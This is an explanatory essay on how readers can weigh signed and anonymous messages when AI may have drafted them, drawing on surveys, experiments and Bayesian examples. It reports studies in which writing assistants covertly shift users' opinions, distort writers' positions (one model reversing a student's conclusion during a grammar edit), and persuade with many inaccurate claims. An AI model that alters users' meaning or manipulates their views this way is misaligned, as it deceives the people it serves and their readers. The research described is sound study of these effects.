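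When the sender claims only to be a veteran or a local resident, readers have nobody to contact to check the claim. They could ask for proof, but providing it might require a survivor of abuse to give up the anonymity that allowed her to write, unless a digital identity system could confirm her claim without revealing her name.

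## What if a person sends an AI-drafted message under their own name?

Calling the supposed sender can expose a forgery, but it won't reveal that a chatbot wrote the comment a real neighbour posted, because she will truthfully confirm that she sent it. The reader knows who is responsible for the comment and what she stands to gain from bus lanes, but not how much of the wording, argument or slant came from the software. Researchers call this *AI-mediated communication*, meaning that one person writes to another and an AI system produces or alters part of the message.

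### What the sender vouches for by signing

If the neighbour wrote the comment herself and asked a chatbot only to correct the spelling, she vouches for all of it, and it deserves the same weight as before, a likelihood ratio of 4.

She may instead have told the chatbot that the lanes work and her journey is quicker, and asked for a comment saying so. The main claim is still hers, so its ratio is still 4, but the supporting arguments may be new to her. If she read the draft, her name on it shows that she found these arguments acceptable, but not that she checked them.

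If the neighbour asked only for "a comment about the bus lanes", the chatbot chose the side. Suppose it praises the lanes equally often whether or not they work. She would post a favourable draft with probability 0.9 if the lanes work and 0.5 if they don't, because she is busy and the draft sounds sensible. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a reader's confidence that the lanes work from 50% to 64%. If she posts the draft unread, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%, however honest she is.

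In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adults in April, 41% said they used AI to help them write, though 18% did so only rarely. Of those who used AI to write, 45% had used it to reword sentences, 22% to write whole messages that they edited and sent, and 14% (about 6% of all adults) to write whole messages that they sent without editing. Some of this last group may have read the message and found nothing to change.

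Even people who are asked to check an AI draft seldom change it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of the proposal. People were told to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the drafts, mostly slightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said this was because it expressed their opinion better. They might take more care with a letter that had consequences.

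Proofreading isn't always harmless either. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three of the AI companies' smaller models 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Across the essays, even minimal edits by a model changed the text more than the students' own revisions did, on a measure that reflects both style and meaning.

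The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay's claims and evidence, so some of these "grammar" edits may have been responses to the comments. But the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more when they had no comments.

### How much signed writing is AI-assisted?

Surveys depend on who answers and what they admit. Researchers can also look for traces of AI in the text, but their estimates vary widely with the method. Suppose a word appears in 1% of documents people write alone and 5% of those written with AI, and now appears in 2% of all documents. The increase of one percentage point shows only that at least 1% of documents involved AI, since most AI-assisted documents don't contain the word. If the 5% figure is right, the true share is 25%, because the word would appear in 2% of documents if a quarter of them were AI-assisted. Real studies combine many words,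 but their minimum and best estimates still differ.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the AI-assisted share of whole collections of text. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) instead ran the detector Pangram on individual texts from US candidates' campaigns. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) covers scientific papers, and a Pangram analysis cited by Abdulhai and colleagues covers peer reviews.

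| Kind of writing | Period | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' financial complaints | Late 2024 | About 18% of text |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of text |
| Job postings by small firms | Late 2024 | Just under 10% |
| Candidates' websites, X posts and emails | 2023–2025 | 7.6% of texts |
| Candidates' emails alone | 2023–2025 | 3.7% of texts |
| Peer reviews for a leading AI conference | 2026 conference | 21% of reviews |
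| Biomedical papers | End of 2025 | Almost 90% of papers |

These figures don't measure the same thing. The biomedical figure includes papers whose English a model polished, while the 21% of peer reviews includes only those that AI generated or heavily edited. Another method produced an estimate of 57% for AI use in scientific papers in 2025. The figure for candidates may be low partly because Pangram misses light editing. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, a rival program labelled 108 as human.

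Political staff seem to have taken up AI quickly in 2025. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted unspaced dashes, which language models often use, in 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. The rate was stable from 2021 to 2024 and about doubled in 2025, when roughly a quarter of releases contained one. The rate also nearly doubled among the 224 offices that published in every year, so new members don't explain the increase, though new staff might. The count doesn't measure what share of releases involved AI, and Czuma treats the result as exploratory because the data failed one of the study's preregistered quality checks.

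Members of Congress have long signed statements that their staff wrote, so readers already know that a politician who signs a statement endorses its position but didn't necessarily write it. They may not assume the same of a neighbour. Disclosure also gives them little help. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one statement about AI across all the campaign websites they searched, and it didn't specify which content was AI-generated.

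### Do readers suspect that a signed message is AI-written?

Zhu and Molnar tested this with 647 US adults in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), and the version published in 2026 added a second experiment with 654 more. In the first experiment, participants imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex: a friend's thank-you note, a nanny application, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them.

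Some participants then rated Alex with no further information. The researchers told others that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had generated the whole message, or that either was possible. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score with an average of about zero.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
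|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who knew that AI had written Alex's message thought much less of Alex. People who didn't know who had written it rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had, so they seem not to have considered that AI might have written it.

Zhu and Molnar also estimate how strongly the "either" group suspected AI. If people average their two possible impressions, weighted by how likely they think each is, the implied probability of AI is (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.39 + 0.94), or about 19%. The group may have suspected AI more than that but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since a false accusation is unpleasant. The same calculation for people who knew nothing gives roughly zero, and at most about 6% given the uncertainty in the data.

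Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, partly because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the participants had used AI for messages on an average of only 2.25 of those 14 days, and this includes light editing, whereas the 19% refers to messages that AI wrote entirely. The sample also came from an online research panel. In YouGov's survey, 17 months later, only 16% of US adults said they wrote with AI at least weekly. Wholly AI-written personal messages may therefore have been so rare in late 2024 that a reader who ignored the possibility would rarely be wrong. The experiment shows that people don't think of AI unless prompted, which will matter more as its use grows.

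The second experiment, seven months later, used different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports the same pattern. Participants who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious than others. Molnar, in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, adds that they penalised known AI use slightly less.

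Both experiments used hypothetical messages, and senders in the AI condition had AI write the entire message. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for AI-assisted messages as well as for wholly AI-written ones. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which the penalty was smaller when the sender of an apology had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

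### How an assistant changes what the sender seems to think

Readers who don't think of AI will attribute the traits of its writing to the sender. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, about 10,000 people rated paragraphs that others had written alone or with AI. The raters did not know that AI might be involved. They judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when they had used AI than when they had written alone. The writers also seemed more hopeful and less angry. Most of the writers said they would not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they had approved the paragraphs that did this.

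The less a sender contributes, the more the model changes how she comes across. Across 20 traits, ratings moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's level of agreement with the proposal, and by 6.0 points when it was asked to improve a finished paragraph.

Abdulhai and colleagues report what seems like the opposite result. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Neutral essays were 69% more common among people who let it write much of the text than among people without access. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to rely on it heavily, and people with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to do so. The tasks also differed, since Röttger's models always received the writer's position, while the chatbot in this study may sometimes have received only the essay question. A model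 may well exaggerate a view it is given and hedge when it isn't given one.

The same habits can affect many senders at once. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tests nine models for slants when they draft or improve posts on contested topics, and notes that LinkedIn already offers to improve its users' posts. If a hundred neighbours use one assistant, its slant will affect all their comments, and averaging the comments won't remove it. A mix of assistants may not help much. Röttger's three models differed in how much they changed readers' impressions, but no two significantly changed any impression in opposite directions.

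When a reviewer submits an AI-written peer review, the judgement may come from the model as well as the wording. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers, one written by a person and one by AI, for a conference that forbade AI-generated reviews. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, but reviewers who break the rule may also be more lenient or less careful. A senior scientist who sees such a review knows the reviewer's name and would naturally take the score as that reviewer's opinion.

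### Can the assistant change the sender's own opinion?

An assistant can also lead a writer to believe what it suggests. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had biased towards one answer. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph supporting that answer, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

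Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, people wrote an essay about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words favouring the tests, which they could insert by pressing the tab key. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in the suggestions, on a five-point scale, than the views of people who wrote alone. The views of the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion also shifted.

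Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions changed less. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* concludes in its abstract that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own text. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why opinions also changed among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, unless they repeated the ideas in their own words.

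Half a point is about an eighth of the scale's range. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people by a similar proportion, though on different issues, and many of those people had probably guessed its aim. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants, by contrast, thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

In the second experiment, people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified food or fracking, and the researchers compared their final views with those they had given weeks before. Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their views. Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme, but the writers did not edit the draft more or become less willing to use it.

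These assistants were told to take a side, and ordinary ones may influence people much less. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such an assistant, calls it an analytic extreme but notes that even supposedly neutral models have systematic political biases. The experiments measured opinions soon after writing, so the effect may fade. The results are most relevant to a campaign that gives supporters a tool for writing to officials, because the campaign can choose the tool's slant. A resident could use the tool to write a letter, come to agree with what it says, sign it sincerely, and express the same opinion if an official phoned her.

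Developers could reduce the distortion in drafts, but they might lose users by doing so. In Röttger's follow-up study, telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several drafts and having software choose the one closest to the writer's own stance cut the added extremity by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI version to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen drafts also sounded less confident and less clear.

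### When effort was evidence of sincerity

The work that went into a signed message used to be a second kind of evidence for the reader. Economists call an action a *costly signal* if people are more willing to spend the time, money or effort it takes when what they want to convey is true. A long apology is a costly signal if people who are sorry are more willing to spend an hour writing it than people who aren't.

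Suppose an apology takes an hour to write, and a friend who is sorry would write one with probability 0.6, while a friend who isn't would do so with probability 0.1. The ratio is 6, so a reader who starts at 50% should become 86% confident that the friend is sorry. Now suppose a chatbot can write the apology in a minute, which raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the reader's confidence to 60%, even if this friend spent an hour on it. The apology is now only weak evidence that the friend is sorry, but its absence is stronger evidence than before that the friend isn't. If no apology comes, the reader's confidence should fall to 20%, compared with 31% when apologies took an hour.

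People do seem to reason like this when they know about the AI. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, participants thought that a sender who used AI had spent less time and mental effort, and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These ratings statistically accounted for the whole penalty. But the same people gave all the ratings, so a general dislike of AI messages could have lowered them all.

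*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) measures something close to the likelihood ratio. Participants judged how strongly they associated a message with a warm person and with a cold one, and an AI label made messages less informative about the sender's character. Some of the messages blamed someone, and others were apologies. Under a purely Bayesian discount, an AI label should make a kind message count less in its sender's favour and a harsh one count less against her.

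Some of the penalty is unrelated to missing evidence. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK. Using AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows made people seem lazier and less caring, even when they finished the text themselves, had good reasons and were open about it. Many participants evidently thought the work was part of what the sender owed the recipient.

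Readers rarely suspect AI, so people who use it to draft messages get credit for effort they didn't make unless they disclose it. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) describes the same split in an experiment with suggested chat replies. People who used the suggestions came across better, but people whose partners suspected them of using them came across worse.

Molnar writes that employers have started to give cover letters less weight and rely more on recommendations and personal contacts. These are harder to fake, but they favour applicants who already have connections.

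An official who receives a single letter from a resident loses less information than an employer does. The letter still shows that she cared enough to contact the office, and her reasons can be just as good, but it no longer shows that she cared enough to spend an evening writing. A long letter is now poor evidence of how strongly she feels. Attending a meeting is better evidence because it still takes an evening.

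### The case for assistance

Writing ability was always an imperfect measure of sincerity. Someone working in a second language might have spent three hours on an apology that a confident writer could finish in one, and it might still have looked careless. If officials pay more attention to fluent letters, they hear disproportionately from educated people, whose opinions on a subject like bus lanes are no better informed than those of bus passengers.

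Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that AI reduces this advantage. Writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unusually unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained under 3. AI also made readers more likely to think that a writer was educated, well paid and a native English speaker.

The same pattern complicates one of the study's more worrying findings. In a later experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than unassisted ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and absent where it had changed little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. But the largest distortions tended to occur where the person's own paragraph was weak, so part of the effect may be that AI turned poor explanations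 into clear ones, and readers are right to give a point more weight once they understand it.

Research on scientific writing gives some support to defenders of AI assistance. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compares 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that AI assistance is not simply a sign of worse scholarship. It emphasizes that AI helps researchers who work across languages. The comparison uses features such as references and authorship, so it can't show whether AI improved any particular paper.

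The benefit may not reach the people who need it most. In Zhu and Molnar's sample from November 2024, people with household incomes above $100,000 used AI for messages on 2.8 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.9 days for those below $50,000. People with doctoral or professional degrees used it about twice as often as people without a college degree. AI was then mostly helping people who already wrote a good deal, though chatbots have since become more familiar.

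### Should a reader discount the sender, the model or neither?

Whether the AI's help matters depends on which part of the message the reader is weighing. The neighbour's statement that her journey is quicker is only as reliable as her honesty and her care in reading what she signed. If she did read it, a chatbot's help with the wording is no reason to doubt it. An argument about traffic that the reader can check is equally strong whoever wrote it.

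It makes sense to discount a message's tone for the model's influence. On Röttger's figures, AI adds about 8 points of apparent confidence. If a reader thinks that a third of signed comments are AI-assisted, she should take 2 or 3 points off the confidence of each one. Like other average discounts, this is too small for a hesitant writer who used AI and unfair to a confident one who didn't. It is also so small that most readers could skip it.

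The assistant's influence on the sender's own opinion is harder to correct for. If an assistant has nudged the neighbour towards liking bus lanes, her comment is sincere, so her motives give no reason to discount it. The reader would need to know which assistant she used, which way it leaned and how far it moved her, and she can't supply the last two if she never noticed the influence. She can still report what she has experienced directly, such as how long her bus took this morning.

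## Does distrusting every anonymous message work?

A reader who can't tell honest comments from planted ones could ignore everything anonymous. This policy would work equally well against a lobbyist and a thousand bot accounts, and she wouldn't need to recognise AI. She also wouldn't need to know how many senders are biased, as she would if she discounted every comment by an average amount.

In the model of fake reviews, a reader who believes every mark has an average squared error of 1/3 on fake reviews and zero on honest ones. If she ignores reviews, her average squared error is 1/12. She would therefore do better to ignore all reviews than to trust them all once more than a quarter are fake. A reader who applies the right discount for 10% fakes would do better to ignore reviews only if the real share of fakes were above about 54%. Ignoring everything is sensible where most messages may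 be planted, but elsewhere it throws away a lot of information.

Ignoring a message is also different from disbelieving it. On the bus-lane forum with one lobbyist in ten, a reader who applied the average discount still went from 50% to 75% confident that the lanes had worked after seeing a favourable comment. If she ignores the comment, she stays at 50%. If she takes anonymous praise as a sign that the lanes have failed, she drops below 50%, so the comment has still persuaded her, but in the opposite direction. An opponent of bus lanes could exploit this by posting clumsy praise for them.

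### Do people start from trust or from doubt?

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes *truth-default theory*, which holds that people accept what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Trusting by default is reasonable if most of what people tell each other is true. This habit would explain why the people who read Alex's emails in Zhu and Molnar's experiments didn't think of AI until somebody mentioned it.

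Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true headlines and of false ones that fact-checkers had debunked. People rated the true headlines as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They also erred towards doubt, underrating true news more than they overrated false news, but this difference was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. Among the 42,074 people whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true news above false news, and 59% leaned towards doubt.

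People showed this doubt clearly when a headline didn't suit their politics, but showed no significant lean towards doubt or belief when it did. Someone who says she trusts nothing online may in practice distrust mainly what she disagrees with. That is worse than doubting everything equally, because it makes her less likely to correct the mistakes she already makes.

The false headlines in most of these studies may have been unusually easy to recognise, since fact-checkers had picked them out. Three of the papers instead used recent headlines collected automatically from news outlets, and their participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. An anonymous comment from a supposed neighbour is partly conversation and partly news, so it isn't obvious whether forum readers would judge it as they judge conversation or as they judge news.

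People say they are very suspicious. In a 2019 survey cited in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. In the paper's own experiments, only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. But stated distrust doesn't predict behaviour well. In surveys, people say they trust news on social media less than news elsewhere, yet Pfänder and Altay note that putting a headline in Facebook's format lowers belief in it much less than those surveys suggest. Gallegos and colleagues found that unattributed arguments persuaded Americans almost as well as the same arguments labelled as coming from a policy expert.

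A message may still influence a reader who has decided to ignore it. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, influenced even viewers who had read a warning, believed it and knew that the video was fake. The researchers couldn't rule out that the framing of the task contributed to the effect.

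### Do warnings and training improve judgment?

Warnings could make people more suspicious. However, the review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) finds only weak support for general warnings that misinformation is common. In one experiment it describes, people read four true and four false stories about COVID-19, and a general warning did not reduce the harm from the false ones. Another warning lowered belief in false headlines, but also in true ones.

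People who reject more false claims after a warning or a training course may just have become more suspicious, like readers who call more texts AI-written without getting better at telling which ones are. Pfänder and Altay imagine two studies. People in the first accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, while people in the second accept 80% and 50%. Both groups have a *d′* of 0.84, so they are equally good at telling true from false, but the first is more suspicious.

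Whether the extra suspicion does any harm depends on how common false headlines are. If half of all headlines are false, both groups are right 65% of the time. If one in ten is false, the trusting group is right 77% of the time and the suspicious one only 53%. In Knapp's model, readers who learn that fakes exist do better, but they also learn how many there are, which a general warning doesn't include.

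Researchers have debated this question most in relation to *inoculation*, which teaches people the common tricks of misinformation before they encounter it, often through a game or short video. Stafford describes the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Early studies reported that trained people caught more false stories. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed some of these studies and also counted the true stories that people had rejected. They concluded that the training had made people more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

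An independent group then ran a new experiment and found much the same. It tested two versions each of fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Among the Americans, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale. Four of the six also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and only the fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the versions had a significant effect. When the researchers contacted the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

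Training in Pakistan seems to have had a similar side effect. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) reports that people labelled both fake and true news as fake.

Defenders of inoculation can cite a meta-analysis that measured people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news separately from their general suspicion of news. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos consistently improved this ability without making people more suspicious overall. If they are right, trainers can teach people to recognise manipulation without making them distrust honest sources.

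Stafford moved some way towards the defenders after reading this, but still had a doubt because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, adding more of them wouldn't remove it. By the formula for correlated guesses, a correlation of just 0.1 between their errors would make 33 experiments worth about eight independent ones. In another pooled analysis, covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, inoculation and media-literacy training instead made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* sets out Altay and Pfänder's plan to analyse individual answers from many research groups, which should be a fairer test.

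Nearly all of this research measures how accurate people think a claim is, and it seldom measures whether the claim changed their minds. A person may doubt a comment in favor of bus lanes and still like bus lanes a little more after reading it. Training in media literacy usually helps people detect misinformation, but it affects their attitudes much less consistently. The experiments with chatbots suggest that a warning reduces persuasion more when it includes which side the source favors, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's did. Nobody can give such a warning about anonymous comments in general, because they favor many different sides.

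### Who loses when readers stop listening?

Some people write anonymously because they would suffer for telling the truth under their own names. Suppose a mechanic at the bus company posts anonymously that the brakes on the new buses are failing. Before reading the post, the council's safety officer put the chance of a brake fault at 2%. If there is a fault, there is a 30% chance that some mechanic will post about it. There is also a 1% chance that a hoaxer will post the same claim, whether or not there is a fault. Such a post is therefore about 31 times as likely to appear if the brakes are faulty than if they are not, which should raise the officer's estimate to 39%.

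If language models make hoaxes ten times as common, the ratio falls to 3.7 and the chance of a fault to 7%. That is still more than three times the chance before the post, and a crash would be far worse than an unnecessary inspection. The officer can send an inspector without believing the mechanic, but if she ignores anonymous posts on principle, her estimate stays at 2% and she sends nobody.

If officials and readers ignored all anonymous messages, many of the people with the best reasons for hiding their names would also fall silent, while well-funded senders would switch to named letters. A survivor of abuse may be unable to give her name, but a campaign with money can find people willing to sign. The 20,000 comments about gas furnaces in Los Angeles all arrived under somebody's name.

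Distrusting every anonymous message also harms real people who are mistaken for machines. Yan's participants called 27.6% of their human teammates AI. On Reddit, where people still write about 98% of replies, a reader who labelled humans and AI as "AI" at the same rates as Yan's participants would be wrong about 98% of the accounts she suspected. *RealityTest* (2026) collects Reddit threads in which people wonder whether they are talking to a machine, and one is about call-centre workers who are tired of callers mistaking them for AI.

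People can also accuse someone of being a bot as a tactic. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, in a 2024 study cited by Elmas, studied public Twitter replies that called another account a bot and found that people increasingly used the accusation to discredit and dehumanise others in political discussions. It lets the accuser avoid answering an argument without giving any evidence. The accused can do little about it, since a language model would also write a fluent and patient reply. Forum rules against such accusations, like the one on r/changemyview, give the accused some protection.

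### Calling real evidence fake

Widespread distrust helps anyone who faces true evidence of wrongdoing. When any recording might be fabricated, a person caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend* in 2019.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a sum in Bayes' rule. A voter sees a damaging recording that has passed a detector. Let *g* be the share of such recordings that she thinks are genuine, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. The probability that this recording is genuine is then

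*g*(1 − *f*) / [*g*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)]

and the liar's dividend is whatever remains when we subtract this from 1. Say the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If the voter thinks that 10% of such recordings are fake, the dividend is about 2%. If she thinks half are fake, it is 17%. The *g* in this formula is her belief, which may have little to do with the true share. Telling the public to trust nothing would therefore make every guilty person's denial more plausible, even if fakes became no more common.

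Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real, embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

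Both versions of the denial worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician after silence, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim that the story was fake. The denials raised support even among supporters of the other party. They mostly failed against video, producing a significant gain in only one of four tests.

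It is less clear that the denials worked by making people doubt the story. In the last experiment, the share of people who thought the politician had really said the words fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. A denial shouldn't change a careful reader's mind much, because guilty and innocent politicians both issue them. If belief did fall, it may be because people hadn't thought of fabrication until the politician mentioned it.

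The experiments also leave unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from the spread of fakes. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did, but not significantly more than a plain "I never said that", which politicians could always use. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also have become more effective, but their design can't test this.

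Grohmann and colleagues found that politicians can also benefit from falsely calling a real video fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

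That gap is large, but comparing the lie with an apology makes lying look better, because an apology confirms the accusation. The experiment therefore can't show that lying works better than saying nothing. A stronger belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, and much of the rest may reflect the harm done by confessing. Still, video may be losing its power to settle arguments. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, reports that watching realistic AI videos disrupted their confidence in authentic ones.

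Distrusting every anonymous message protects the public against fabricated stories, but makes it easier for guilty politicians to dismiss true ones as fake. Fact-checking avoids this tradeoff. In a further experiment by the researchers who ran the five American experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain from falsely calling a story fake.

### Weighing arguments and setting testimony aside

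A reader can apply the same idea to each claim in an anonymous comment. If the writer links to the bus company's timings, she can look them up, and she can give little weight to testimony such as his report of a quicker journey.

How much weight an anonymous report deserves depends on how often people invent such claims, and the calculation is the same as for forged messages. A neighbour's favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If half of the accounts that might post belong to a system that always invents praise, the ratio drops to 1.4, and a report raises the reader's confidence from 50% to just 58%. She applies this average discount only to the claims that might be invented, and gives the rest of the comment its usual weight.

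This policy depends on the reader checking the facts. The largest study of AI persuasion so far shows how people respond to facts they don't check.

### What persuaded 76,977 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model argued for a set position over two to ten turns, and the researchers compared people's views afterwards with those of a control group that had no such conversation. They also randomly assigned the model one of eight styles, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and giving facts and evidence.

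Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, the most of the eight styles tested, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Styles that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The researchers randomised the styles but not the number of claims, so the claims may not be the whole cause. With only eight styles, the correlation is also uncertain (0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99).

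These were conversations. A forum comment is closer to a single 200-word message, which moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Participants also had a financial reason to start the conversation, while people scrolling through a forum may not read twenty claims on any topic.

People seem to respond to evidence, which is good for a reader who judges content alone, but that evidence is not always accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. By these figures, inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to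 more than nine.

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, style and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make messages more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate ones added anything. The errors look more like a by-product of generating more claims. This doesn't help the reader much, because the least accurate combinations were also the most persuasive, so inaccurate claims could hardly have hurt the models' credibility much. Participants apparently took the number of facts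 as a sign of a strong case, even though a machine can produce any number of them.

### Five true facts

A reader who checked every claim could still be misled by a sender who states only true facts but chooses which ones to state. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about the bus lanes, such as journey times on particular routes. Each independently favours the lanes with probability 0.6 if the lanes work and 0.4 if they don't. If a neighbour happens to know five of these facts, and all five are favourable, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6. A reader who started at 50% should become 88% confident that the lanes work.

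Now suppose a campaign looks through all 20 and posts five favourable ones. It can do this almost whatever the truth is, because at least five will be favourable more than 99.9% of the time if the lanes work and 95% of the time if they don't. The ratio is 1.05, so the reader should end up 51% confident that the lanes work. The two comments might have the same wording, and every fact in them might be true. To judge how strongly the facts support the claim, she needs to know how the writer chose them, and that depends on who he is and what he wants.

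She could avoid this problem if she knew that there were 20 facts, because she would then ask about the other 15 when a comment gave five favourable ones. But on most subjects nobody knows how many facts there are. She can still look for evidence that the comment left out, which is more useful than confirming the evidence it included, though few people think of doing so.

### Can an AI do the checking?

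A language model can write 22 claims in a few seconds. A reader who spends five minutes checking each one would need nearly two hours. She can save time by checking a few at random. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate, three checks have a 66% chance of catching at least one bad claim, and five have an 83% chance. If she finds one, she knows that the writer was careless or dishonest, and that she shouldn't count the remaining claims as separate pieces of evidence.

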